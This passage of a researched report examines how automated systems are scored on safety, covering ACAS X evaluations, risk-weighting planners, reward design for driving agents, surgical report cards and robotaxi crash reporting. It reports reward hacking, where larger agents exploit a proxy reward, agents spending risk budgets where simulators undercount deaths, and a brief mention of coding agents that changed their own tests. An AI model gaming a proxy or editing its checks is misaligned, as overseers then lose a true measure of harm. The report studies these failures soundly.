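Holland and colleagues judged safety by the risk ratio, which is the number of near misses with the system divided by the number without any system. It was 3.60 per cent for TCAS and 1.48 per cent for the ninth version, which is 59 per cent lower. They also separated the near misses that the system failed to prevent from those that it caused by sending an aircraft the wrong way. The risk ratio for caused near misses fell by half, from 1.62 to 0.81 per cent, but their share of all remaining near misses rose from 45 to 55 per cent. Further improvement would therefore depend more on avoiding wrong instructions.

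### Results outside the developers' simulations

Later evaluations found a smaller safety gain than the developers had reported, but about the same reduction in alerts. The main one, EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022), tested the airliner version on simulated European encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours. A document from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, reports a similar safety gain.

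| Evaluation | Safety gain over TCAS | Reduction in alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Kochenderfer and colleagues | 47% | 40% |
| Holland and colleagues | 59% | 59% |
| ICAO | About 20% | Not quantified |
| EUROCONTROL, all pilots comply | 16% to 24% | About 60% |
| EUROCONTROL, one pilot does not comply | About 47% | No separate figure |

(Kochenderfer and colleagues also give the safety gain as 54 per cent, but judging by their risk ratios of 0.0896 and 0.0480, that appears to be the share of TCAS's risk that remained. One passage by Holland and colleagues gives the reduction in alerts as 50 per cent.)

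The optimiser's curse could explain the fall from 59 to about 20 per cent, since the developers had tuned the table partly on the results of their own simulations. But the evaluations also used different software versions and different traffic, and the choice of encounters strongly affects the result. Even for TCAS, the risk ratio was 9.0 per cent in the developers' 2012 paper and 3.6 per cent a year later. Katz and colleagues cite an estimate that TCAS cuts the risk by a factor of 8 if one aircraft carries it and by a factor of 62 if both do and both pilots comply. Changing the proportion of equipped aircraft can therefore alter the result more than changing the software.

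ACAS X improves most on TCAS when one pilot doesn't follow the system's instructions. TCAS handled such a case badly in 2002, when two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew had obeyed an air traffic controller instead of TCAS, and TCAS had not allowed for this. The model behind ACAS X includes uncertainty about pilots' responses.

The average also hides some situations in which ACAS X does worse than TCAS. EUROCONTROL found TCAS more effective between 5,000 and 13,500 feet when both aircraft carry a collision-avoidance system, although the difference was only about a tenth of ACAS X's overall benefit. ACAS X alerted pilots in 85 per cent of very close encounters, compared with 97 per cent for TCAS. The missing alerts were all in encounters where the aircraft approached each other very slowly, and EUROCONTROL found no harm to safety in simulation. In the 2012 tests, ACAS X issued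 2,783 more alerts than TCAS on approaches to parallel runways, a procedure the developers had left out of their model.

These safety figures all come from simulation. The developers flew 279 scripted encounters, and a later trial carried the system around the United States for nine months. Both led to changes, but both were far too short to measure the risk of collision. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that RTCA, the US standards body, accepted ACAS X in September 2018. European law now lets airliners carry either system, according to FlightGlobal. According to undated FAA slides, however, nobody had obtained or even applied for certification under the agency's 2020 standard for the equipment. A long service record to compare with the simulations may therefore not exist for some time.

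Engineers can also use optimisation to look for weaknesses in the table. In adaptive stress testing, a reinforcement learning system controls the simulated surroundings and searches for the most likely events that end in a failure. This can reveal cases that random simulation would rarely include, but it doesn't estimate the overall risk.

### Whose risk a planner counts

When several aircraft come close at once, ACAS X judges each manoeuvre by its worst expected result with any one aircraft, rather than by the sum across all of them, and picks the least bad. Suppose a climb has a 4 per cent chance of a near miss with each of two aircraft, while a descent has a 5 per cent chance with one and none with the other. The system would climb, although the expected number of near misses is 0.08 for the climb and 0.05 for the descent.

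Geisslinger and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, deliberately depart from the plain sum. Their planner considers many possible paths for a car. For each path, it calculates each road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do. If the chance of hitting a cyclist is 1 in 100,000 and a collision would kill the cyclist one time in ten, the cyclist's risk of death is one in a million.

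A planner that only minimised expected deaths would add these risks together and pick the path with the lowest total. Geisslinger and colleagues also give priority to the person at greatest risk, favour equal treatment, consider who is responsible for the danger and set a maximum acceptable risk. These additions can change the choice, as in this invented case. A car is about to overtake a cyclist and can either pass close by or move out towards oncoming traffic.

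| Expected deaths per million passes | Pass close | Move out |
|---|---|---|
| Car's passenger | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Cyclist | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Oncoming driver | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Highest individual risk | 1.5 | 0.7 |

A planner that minimises only the total risk will pass close to the cyclist. One that minimises the total plus *w* times the highest individual risk will give the cyclist more room if *w* is above 0.375. This more than halves the cyclist's risk but adds 0.3 deaths per million passes. If the estimates are right, an added principle can spread the risk differently, but it can't lower the total below what a pure minimiser achieves from the same list of paths.

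A planner that optimises only an equality term can reduce the differences in risk between people by raising the risk of whoever is safest, without making anyone safer. The objective must also include total risk to prevent this.

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) examines the earlier choice of whose harm to count. It defines risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle when the vehicle has limited knowledge of its surroundings, then presents a planner that can switch to the perspective of any other road user. In the table above, a planner that counts only the passenger's risk would pass close, even if the cyclist's risk were ten times as high and the total for passing close were 15.2 deaths per million. A company could truthfully describe such a planner as minimising risk, so a regulator needs to know whose risk the software includes.

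### What a crash costs a learning agent

Learning agents have no such explicit list of risks. They discover by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, so the size of the penalty for a crash matters a great deal. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a collaboration between Bosch and the University of Texas at Austin, Knox and colleagues (2021) audited the reward functions in published self-driving research and found flaws in nearly all of them. One of their checks was to work out how often a car would have to crash before the reward function favoured leaving it parked.

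If a car earns *r* points per kilometre and loses *K* points per crash, its average reward per kilometre is *r* − *K*/*D*, where *D* is the distance between crashes. A parked car earns nothing, so driving scores higher than parking whenever *D* is greater than *K*/*r*.

Suppose a reward function gives one point per metre and deducts a seemingly severe 1,000 points per crash. Since *r* is 1,000 points per kilometre, the break-even distance is one kilometre, and any car that crashes less than once per kilometre gets a positive score. American drivers are involved in about one police-recorded crash per 300,000 miles (490,000 kilometres). For cars that crash more often than that to score below zero, the penalty would have to be about 490 million points. Breaking even at the US rate of 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles would require a penalty of about 145 billion points per death.

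An agent with a low crash penalty won't necessarily crash every kilometre, because it still scores higher by avoiding a crash when doing so loses it no other points. The size of the penalty matters when safety and speed conflict. Suppose a training run lasts a fixed time, and doubling the car's speed from 10 to 20 metres per second earns 10 more points per second. With a penalty of 1,000 points per crash, the higher speed increases the total score if it causes fewer than one extra crash per 100 seconds on average.

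Adding a penalty for delay can make crashing score better than waiting. If an agent loses one point per second and 1,000 points for a crash, which ends the run, then it loses 1,200 points by waiting 20 minutes in a queue but only 1,000 by crashing immediately.

Researchers probably choose small penalties because large ones make learning difficult. An untrained agent crashes constantly, and if every crash loses it hundreds of millions of points, it will first learn to stay parked. A small penalty may be a sensible way to start training, but the resulting score doesn't measure whether the car is safe. ACAS X had a similar trade-off between alerts and near misses, but its developers chose the penalties openly and checked both quantities separately.

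### More capable agents, worse results

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested whether more capable agents do better or worse when trained on a flawed reward. They trained agents of varying capacity on nine altered reward functions, or proxies, across four simulated environments. They then scored the agents' behaviour with the true reward.

They sorted the flaws into three types, all of which can occur in a harm score:

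- *Misweighting.* The proxy includes the right quantities in the wrong proportions. In the traffic task, the true reward might combine commuting time with acceleration, which stands for carbon emissions, while the proxy gives acceleration too little weight. Too small a penalty for a crash is the same mistake.
- *Ontology.* The proxy uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, as ACAS X does when it counts near misses instead of collisions.
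- *Scope.* The proxy covers only part of the area or period that matters. A fleet that counts only crashes in which its own cars make contact has a score of this kind.

The traffic task included a car that had to join a motorway from a slip road. The proxy was the average speed of all cars, and the true goal was a short average commute. Agents with smaller neural networks let the car join, but those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road, which scored higher on the proxy because joining would have slowed the other cars.

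An invented example shows why the two measures disagree. Suppose 20 cars are on the motorway at 60 miles an hour, and one more car joining would slow all 21 to 50. If that car stops instead, the average speed is 57 miles an hour, so the proxy improves. On a ten-mile journey, the average time is 12 minutes if the car joins. If it stays stopped for so long that its journey takes two hours, the average rises to about 15 minutes, even though the other 20 cars arrive sooner.

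Pan and colleagues use the term "phase transition" for such a sudden change in behaviour as capacity grows. Phase transitions limit what developers can learn from testing a smaller agent first. A series of agents may improve steadily on both the proxy and the true reward until one is capable enough to find the loophole, and the earlier results may show no sign that this will happen.

The experiments used small networks in simplified worlds, and the researchers built the flaws in on purpose, so we can't infer from the results how often a commercial driving system would do the same. They do suggest that developers should compute the true outcome separately for every new version, especially when the proxy improves by more than expected.

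### A ceiling on harm

Instead of choosing a penalty, developers can set a ceiling. In constrained reinforcement learning, an agent maximises performance *P* while keeping expected harm *H* at or below a limit *d*:

maximise *P*(π) subject to *H*(π) ≤ *d*,

where π is the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions. A common method turns this back into a penalty, but lets the training procedure find its size. The agent maximises *P*(π) − *λ* · (*H*(π) − *d*), and after each batch of training the price of harm changes to

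*λ* ← max(0, *λ* + *η* · (*Ĥ* − *d*)),

where *Ĥ* is the measured harm and *η* controls the size of the adjustment. If harm is above the ceiling, *λ* rises and the agent becomes more cautious. If harm is below the ceiling, *λ* falls. ACAS X's developers did something similar by hand when they changed the cost of reversals after each evaluation.

The method avoids the arbitrary penalties that Knox and colleagues criticised, and it makes the permitted amount of harm explicit.

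Deaths are too rare to supply *Ĥ* directly. Suppose the ceiling is one death per 100 million miles and the agent's true rate is five. A batch of a million simulated miles has a 95 per cent chance of containing no deaths, so *λ* will usually fall although the agent is over the ceiling. When a batch contains one death, the measured rate is 100 per 100 million miles and *λ* jumps. These adjustments average out correctly only over a very large number of batches. Developers will therefore prefer a smoother estimate, perhaps from near misses or an injury-risk curve, and the ceiling then applies to that estimate instead of to deaths.

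An optimiser can exploit errors in estimates of expected deaths. For example, a delivery fleet might be allowed to cause at most one expected death a year, as estimated by a simulator. By day, the fleet can make 100,000 deliveries per expected death, and the simulator's estimate is accurate. At night it can make only 80,000, but the simulator misses three quarters of the deaths because it represents pedestrians in dark clothes badly, so the estimate is 320,000. An agent that maximises deliveries within the limit will make them all at night. It will make 320,000 a year, with an estimated one death, but the true expected number is four.

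The ceiling makes the error worse than a simple average over day and night, because the agent uses its whole allowance where the estimate is most wrong. One remedy is to multiply the estimate by a safety factor wherever there is little evidence. With a factor of five for night driving, the estimated number of deliveries per death falls to 64,000, and the agent will drive by day. This works only if the engineers know where they have little evidence.

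A constrained agent can also have several ceilings, including one on individual risk like the one in the launch rules. Each added ceiling closes one gap but needs its own estimate.

Some software agents, like the coding agents that changed their own tests, exploit a score much more directly. A fixed table like ACAS X's can't do this, because it doesn't change in flight and other organisations run their own tests on it. A car's planner normally can't either, because it has no access to its developers' simulator.

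A planner that calculates harm from what its sensors detect can influence its score without changing any code. If it assigns no risk to people it can't detect, a path behind a parked lorry will score as safer than one with a clear view of a crossing where three people are waiting. Engineers can remove that advantage by making the planner assume that someone may step out from any hidden area, with a probability taken from accident data, and include that risk in the harm score.

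## Records of companies and hospitals judged by crashes or deaths

A surgeon can lower the death rate among her patients by operating on healthier people. Hospitals faced this problem long before robotaxi companies did, because in the early 1990s some American states began publishing death rates for heart surgery.

### Surgeons' report cards

New York began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992. Pennsylvania began publishing both in November 1992. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, so that surgeons would not look worse for taking hard cases.

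*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) explains why surgeons might avoid very ill patients even when report cards adjust death rates for how ill patients were. A surgeon knows things about a patient that no database contains, and can turn away someone who is sicker than the records suggest. She also has few cases a year, so a couple of unlucky deaths, which are more likely among the very ill, can put her at the bottom of the ranking. In one survey the paper cites, 63 per cent of heart surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

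A hospital judged by deaths after surgery can improve its record while causing more deaths if it turns away very ill patients. Suppose 2 per cent of fairly healthy patients die with or without surgery, while very ill patients die 10 per cent of the time with surgery and 20 per cent without it. If the hospital operates only on the fairly healthy patients, its death rate after surgery falls to 2 per cent, but the death rate among the very ill patients it turns away rises from 10 to 20 per cent.

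| | Before publication | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly healthy patients who have surgery | 80 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Very ill patients who have surgery | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Expected deaths among surgical patients | 3.6 | 2 |
| Published death rate | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Expected deaths among all 120 patients | 4 | 6 |

Adjusting for risk would correct the published rate only if the state's statisticians could tell the two groups apart.

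To find out whether anything like this had happened, Dranove and colleagues studied older people admitted to hospital with a heart attack. Surgeons could not choose these patients, because ambulances bring them in whatever their prospects. Using records of nearly 1.8 million heart attack patients from 1987 to 1994, they compared the change in New York and Pennsylvania with the change in other states.

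Bypass patients did become healthier. The study measured illness by hospital spending on each patient in the year before treatment. Between 1990 and 1994, average spending fell by 7 per cent for bypass patients in the two states and hardly changed for those elsewhere. There was no such fall among heart attack patients. They became slightly more likely to have a bypass, but all the extra operations went to the less ill. Sicker patients had fewer angioplasties, a less invasive way to open a blocked artery, and waited longer for treatment.

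The effect on deaths depends on which patients one counts. Among bypass patients, deaths within a year fell by about one percentage point, and earlier researchers had read similar figures as proof that care had improved. Among all heart attack patients, deaths within a year rose by 0.45 points from a base of 33 per cent, a rise that chance could explain. The harm to sicker patients is clearer in their readmissions for heart failure, which rose by about 2 points from a base of 9.4 per cent. So the study gives fairly strong evidence that the report cards made very ill patients worse off, but only weak evidence that they caused deaths.

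Some of the effects were good. Teaching hospitals, which probably had better surgeons on average, treated a larger share of the severely ill. The data cover at most four years of report cards, and weak surgeons may need longer than that to improve or quit. Healthcare Economist (2012), a blog, notes that a later study also found both better care and more selection of patients when report cards were public, so publicity seems to produce both.

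Automated systems can also refuse hard cases, and more thoroughly than a surgeon can, since one software change makes every car refuse trips in heavy rain. As in the heart study, the remedy is to count everyone the system might have served. For a fleet, that means every trip people request in a fixed area, including the refused ones. For a diagnostic model, it means every patient who comes to the clinic, including those it passes to a doctor.

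Refusing hard cases is less clearly harmful when a robotaxi does it than when a surgeon does. A very ill patient whom a surgeon turns away may get a worse treatment, but a passenger whom a robotaxi turns away in the rain gets a human driver, who may well be safer. Refusing increases deaths only when the alternative is more dangerous, so a regulator needs to know what happened on the refused trips before treating refusals as gaming.

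### Penalties for readmission

Since 2012 Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, has cut payments to hospitals where unusually many patients return within 30 days of discharge. Readmission is a proxy for poor care, but a patient who dies at home can't be readmitted. Suppose that out of 100 heart-failure patients, 20 return and 8 die. If the hospital becomes slower to take people back and two of the 20 die at home instead, its deaths rise to 10, but its readmissions fall to 18, which reduces its penalty.

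Researchers disagree about whether this happened. Some found that deaths among heart-failure patients rose after the policy began, while readmissions fell. Others replied that these deaths were already rising and that the trend did not change when the penalties began. The dispute is hard to settle because the policy covered most American hospitals at once, leaving no large group of unaffected states for comparison, as there was in the heart surgery study. A regulator could avoid this problem by introducing a safety target for AI systems in some places before others. Publishing deaths alongside the proxy would also help, since a hospital couldn't then improve its record by letting deaths replace readmissions.

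### What American crash reports contain

NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, collects crash reports from companies that make or run automated cars. The current rules, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. A company has five days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist, an airbag opened, or a tow truck removed a vehicle. Less serious crashes go into monthly reports if they meet the damage threshold described earlier.

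The definitions close some of the gaps that earlier sections described. A company must report a crash if the software was in control at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if a passenger took over at the last moment. The order also covers crashes in which the automated car touched nothing but contributed, or allegedly contributed, to a collision between others, which Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out. A company can't wait until it has verified a crash, because a news story or a lawsuit is enough to start the reporting period.

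However, the order doesn't require companies to report mileage, so outsiders can't calculate crash rates for most of Waymo's competitors. A company can choose to publish its mileage only when the rate looks good. Requiring mileage is probably the easiest improvement to make, because companies already know the figure and an inspector can check it against the cars' odometers. Companies would need to break it down by type of road, software version and whether a person was supervising. Otherwise, they could still hide a bad rate by averaging in easier miles.

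Companies may also ask NHTSA to keep parts of a report confidential: the version of the automation system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA still receives these details, but without them outsiders can't link a crash to a particular version or judge what caused it.

Even complete reports are hard to use. Jang began with 3,773 filings and was left with 2,668 distinct crashes on public roads after removing duplicates, older versions of reports and other cases that didn't qualify. Companies also describe the same situation differently. For a car with nobody aboard to drive it, Waymo enters "None" as the type of driver, while Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, entered a remote operator. A researcher who counts only "None" as driverless gets 456 crashes for 2021 to 2024, of which 455 are Waymo's. Including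 remote operators raises the total to 576. At least 18 per cent of the written accounts of crashes in which an airbag opened don't mention the airbag. Having every company choose from the same list of clearly defined answers would remove much of this confusion.

### Tesla's robotaxi reports

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. In *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows*, Jacobs (2026) writes that the cars had nine reported crashes over roughly 500,000 miles between July and November, or one every 55,000 miles. Jacobs compares this with one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles for human drivers, or one crash per 200,000 miles including unreported crashes.

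Chance doesn't explain the gap, because with nine crashes the 95 per cent range runs from one crash per 29,000 miles to one per 121,000. But the comparison is unfair to Tesla's cars in that the company has to report bumps that few drivers would mention to the police. It also flatters the software, because each car carried a safety monitor in the front passenger seat, ready to intervene. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Robotaxis’ keep crashing despite ‘safety monitors’* points out that nobody outside the company knows how many crashes the monitors prevented.

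Redaction made this impossible to determine. CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026) reports 14 crashes by February 2026, two of them with minor injuries. Fortune (2026) found that Tesla was the only company to withhold the details of every crash. It also describes a July 2025 crash that Tesla first reported as property damage only and later changed to include a hospital visit. The order requires companies to update their reports when they learn something new, so the change isn't evidence of concealment. Because reports can change in this way, recent ones may understate how badly people were hurt.

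Full accounts of 17 crashes up to March 2026 have since become public. EVwire (2026) gives their average speed as 5.9 miles an hour, and in several of them another road user hit a stationary Tesla. The redactions had therefore hidden some evidence in Tesla's favour. An independent reviewer could now judge what the software contributed to each crash. With only 17 crashes, such a review is more informative than a raw count, but the companies write the accounts, so the reviewer also needs the cars' recordings.

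Tesla later began running cars without monitors and publishing its own figures. In July 2026 it claimed "zero notable incidents" over more than 380,000 miles without monitors (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). At human drivers' injury-crash rate in the areas where Waymo operates, a fleet would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and have a 24 per cent chance of having none. The company can also define "notable" after seeing the crashes.

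Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026) reports that Tesla's robotaxis drove 3.1 million miles without a monitor between 22 January and 18 October 2026 and injured nobody. Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. However, Tesla counts an injury only if the robotaxi made the first contact. It describes one crash it left out, in which a vehicle knocked an SUV into a robotaxi waiting at a stop sign and someone went to hospital.

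The human figure needs the same exclusion, as with Waymo's blameless crashes. If the 9.1 covers all injury crashes, and human drivers made first contact in half of them, a fair prediction would be about 4.5. A fleet no safer than human drivers would then record zero only about 1 per cent of the time, so the result would still favour Tesla, though by less than the published comparison suggests. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026) reports that Tesla's driverless cars mostly keep to limited areas at low speeds and avoid highways, so the human figure would also need to come from similar streets.

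A company's safety record can depend on how it defines injuries and collisions. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reports that a Tesla robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles an hour in September 2026, and that one of its two riders claimed to have sought medical care. It isn't clear whether a monitor was aboard. If not, Tesla's count of zero seems to depend on either treating the claim as unproven or not counting the pothole impact as a collision. NHTSA's order includes alleged injuries for this reason.

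Another federal file covers some of Tesla's harder driving. UA.News lists four crashes from September 2026 in which test drivers were supervising Cybercabs, Tesla's new two-seat robotaxis. One happened at 53 miles an hour on a highway, and two of the others caused minor injuries. They count as driver-assistance crashes, so they are outside both the driverless crash file and the 3.1 million miles. Tesla withheld the written accounts of all four. None of this is improper, but anyone who reads only the driverless file will see 43 Tesla reports with a median speed of 1 mile an hour.

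In December 2026 Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether this included supervised driving. Dividing the 43 reports by 3.1 million miles gives one crash per 72,000 miles, and dividing them by 10 million gives one per 233,000. Neither is a proper rate, because the 43 include crashes with monitors aboard, while the 3.1 million leaves out miles driven with monitors and nobody outside Tesla knows whether the 10 million includes them.

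These figures are weak evidence about deaths. Even 3.1 million miles without a death rules out only rates above about 97 deaths per 100 million miles, more than 80 times the US average.

### Counting human takeovers

For years, California required companies testing automated cars on its roads to report how often a human driver had to take over. Journalists and investors used the reports to rank companies by miles per takeover, although the counts were a poor basis for comparison. A company could improve its rank by testing on quiet roads, or by deciding that many takeovers had nothing to do with safety.

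The company could also tell its test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which is worse because takeovers prevent crashes. Suppose drivers take over in 100 doubtful situations, two of which would otherwise have ended in a crash. If the company tells them to act only when a crash looks certain, they might take over ten times and prevent only one of the two crashes. Its takeover count would fall by 90 per cent without any falsification, but there would be one more crash.

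A more useful count would include only the takeovers that prevented a crash. Engineers can estimate that number by replaying each situation in a simulator, but the result then depends on the simulator and on who runs it.

Help from remote operators raises the same issue today. UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control* (2026) describes five reported crashes in which a remote operator had taken control beforehand. In one, the operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its operators step in, so five crashes could mean that remote driving is dangerous or that it is very common. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that its staff advise the software but had not driven the cars remotely. Requiring companies to report the number of interventions would help, provided that nobody ranked companies by that number.

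### The Uber crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 had software designed to delay its response to a possible collision. The delay was meant to prevent false alarms, because braking hard for harmless objects such as plastic bags makes the ride unpleasant and may cause rear-end crashes. When Herzberg crossed the road in front of the car, the software delayed braking, and the safety driver did not intervene in time.

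A car at 40 miles an hour that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in about 23 metres, so it can avoid a pedestrian it recognises 25 metres away if it brakes at once. If it waits one second, it travels about 18 metres before braking and hits the pedestrian at about 33 miles an hour. On the made-up injury curve used earlier, that delay raises the chance of death from zero to 12 per cent.

Every false alarm that the delay prevents makes the ride smoother, and engineers can count that benefit daily. The delay does harm only in the rare case where the alarm is real. A team that judged its software by the number of sudden stops would therefore see the delay as an improvement, just as it would with the gentler brakes described earlier. The number of sudden stops is thus a bad proxy for safety, but this isn't evidence that Uber was trying to make its record look better than it was. Uber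 also relied on the safety driver to intervene during the delay, and plainly overestimated how well people watch a machine that rarely requires them to act.

### Cruise and the missing part of the account

Before its own serious crash, Cruise published a benchmark of human driving to compare with its robotaxis. Safe Autonomy (2023), a blog about automated vehicles, examined the benchmark on 30 September 2023. The data came from ride-hail drivers in leased cars, and almost a third of the drivers were under 30. Such drivers probably crash more than most people, so a robotaxi could beat them without being safer than the average driver. Another analysis that the blog cites estimated that Cruise and Waymo had crash rates four to eight times that of average US drivers, but about the same as that of ride-hail drivers in California.

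The blog also objected to Cruise's emphasis on crashes in which its cars were at fault, because a good driver avoids many crashes that would have been someone else's fault. Days later, in October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, who ended up in the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath and dragged her 20 feet (Streetsblog, *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar*). Cruise's first account to regulators left out the dragging.

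Moving out of traffic after a collision is usually sensible, but the software erred by pulling over without working out where the woman was. Leaving the pull-over out of the account was a different kind of failure, because it kept the regulators from learning about a danger in cars still on the road. Even if nothing had been concealed, a count of at-fault crashes could have missed this danger because a human driver caused the first collision, and a count of deaths would have missed it because the woman survived.

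One way to avoid a flattering benchmark is to use a fixed model of a human driver. Safe Autonomy describes how Waymo in 2022 compared its software with a model of a driver who is never impaired and always watches the danger. This settles which human drivers to use and sets a higher standard than the average driver. But Waymo ran the comparison on reconstructions of crashes involving human drivers, so it couldn't reveal mistakes that only a machine would make. For example, a machine might run someone over and then drive on without checking where the person was, which few people would do.

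Some harm involves no collision. In 2022 a Cruise car blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire in which people were hurt, and the engine got through only because the driver of a rubbish lorry moved his vehicle. If someone had died in the fire because of the delay, the death would not have appeared in any crash report. Fire and ambulance services could record such delays themselves, and a company would find it hard to influence those records.

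The main defence against concealment is an audit that starts from police, hospital and insurance records rather than the company's own reports. An auditor who checks only a sample of filed reports will never find a crash that nobody filed. A fairly small sample from the outside records is enough. If a company has left out one crash in ten, checking 30 crashes at random gives a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one that is missing. For each crash in the sample, the auditor also needs the car's recordings from before the first contact until the car has stopped for good and everyone is clear of it. A recording that ended at the first stop would not have shown the dragging in San Francisco.

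Without such checks, fines are less likely to deter companies from hiding crashes. NHTSA can seek up to $27,874 a day for an incomplete or untruthful report, so hiding one crash for 100 days could cost up to about $2.8 million. If the chance of discovery is one in twenty, the expected fine is at most about $140,000, a small sum for a company whose permits may depend on the report.

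## Surveys, ethics and law: what a lower death total leaves out

Even a complete and honest count of deaths doesn't show who died or how. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine driverless cars that halve road deaths but harm only children getting on or off school buses. They also imagine cars that cut pedestrian deaths by 90 per cent, with every remaining death caused by a car rolling through a stop sign. Both cases exaggerate real events. A Tesla hit a student leaving a school bus, and Tesla recalled 53,822 cars whose software let them roll through stop signs.

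Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a lawyer, argue that a positive risk balance, meaning no more total harm than human drivers would cause, is necessary for driverless cars but not sufficient. Part of their argument predicts what the public will tolerate, and part concerns what is fair or lawful. These can differ, since the public may tolerate something unfair.

### Who bears the risk

In *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2021) gives a milder case, in which an automated vehicle kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives but may still be unacceptable. In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines robotaxis that never kill their affluent riders but triple the risk to pedestrians. About 7,500 of the roughly 40,000 people who die on US roads each year are pedestrians, so pedestrian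 deaths would rise to about 22,500 while the total fell by almost half.

One possible fix is to give some deaths extra weight. The table shows how much weight the added deaths need before each change no longer looks like an improvement. The last two rows use a baseline of 40,000 deaths a year and leave out the few children who already die in these ways.

| Case | Deaths prevented | Deaths added | Break-even weight |
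|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer occupants die, more pedestrians (Goodall) | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Riders are safe, pedestrian deaths triple (Koopman) | 32,500 | 15,000 | 2.2 |
| Only children at school crossings die (Koopman) | 40,000 | 10,000 | 4 |
| Only children at school buses die (Koopman and Widen) | 40,000 | 20,000 | 2 |

A weight of 3 on the deaths of pedestrians and children would rule out the school-bus case but allow the one in which cars kill 10,000 children at crossings. Koopman concludes that no set of weights is adequate, because a weighted sum always allows one group's concerns to override another's. He prefers what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, which means setting a minimum for each requirement and accepting any design that meets them all.

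An engineer can account for the distribution of risk and still use expected fatalities, by minimising total deaths on the condition that no group suffers more deaths than it does now. All four cases fail that condition, however many other lives they save. The launch rules similarly cap the risk to each individual as well as the total.

Menon and Alexander (2018) argue in *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* that anyone who moves risk from some people to others must justify it explicitly, even if the total risk falls. They are concerned with both how much risk a group bears and its share of the total. A larger share alone seems a poor reason to object. If pedestrian deaths fell from 7,500 to 5,000 and all other deaths from 32,500 to 5,000, pedestrians' share of deaths would rise from 19 to 50 per cent even though they would be safer.

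An increase in one group's deaths is not always wrong, either. Menon and Alexander point out that compulsory vaccination lowers overall mortality but harms a few vulnerable people. A strict limit on such increases would forbid it. The limit would also forbid Goodall's vehicle, and 900 more people would die. The limit is easier to defend as a demand for redesign. If the cars kill more pedestrians because they drive too fast in towns, the company can lower their speed there and keep most of the benefit for occupants. A regulator would have to weigh pedestrian deaths against occupants' lives saved only if no such fix existed.

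Checking a separate limit for each group takes much more evidence than checking a single total. Pedestrians account for about 19 per cent of US road deaths, so a fleet would have to drive about 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian to show with 95 per cent confidence that it is no worse for them than human drivers. That would take seven years at Waymo's present pace. More checks also produce more false alarms. If a regulator checks 20 groups, and each check has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing a fleet that is exactly at the limit, the fleet has a 64 per cent chance of failing at least one.

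A company that divides its results into too few groups can hide a danger inside a good average. To prevent this, Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* proposes requiring both a roughly tenfold improvement overall and performance no worse than human driving in any single set of operating conditions. Whoever defines the conditions can still influence the result, since merging school zones with the quiet streets around them could conceal a problem at the school crossings.

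Real incidents do cluster geographically. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department were around the Tenderloin, a small, disadvantaged district. But the Tenderloin also has unusually many emergency calls, so the count doesn't show that the cars behaved worse there than elsewhere.

A limit for each group should also apply to the group's total deaths, not to its deaths per vehicle mile. According to Goodall's figures, US buses kill 1.6 people outside the vehicle per 100 million miles, twice the rate for cars. If one bus replaces five cars on the same route, deaths outside the vehicle fall from 4.0 to 1.6 for every 100 million miles the bus drives, even though the bus's higher rate makes the change look like a transfer of risk from passengers to pedestrians.

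### Compared with what?

A fleet can also make everyone safer than before without its computer driver deserving the credit. Koopman and Widen describe a fleet with 10 per cent fewer deaths than human-driven cars, entirely because its cars have automatic emergency braking and many older cars don't. Switching on the computer driver makes the same car less safe, but the brakes save enough lives to hide this. They call this offset a risk subsidy.

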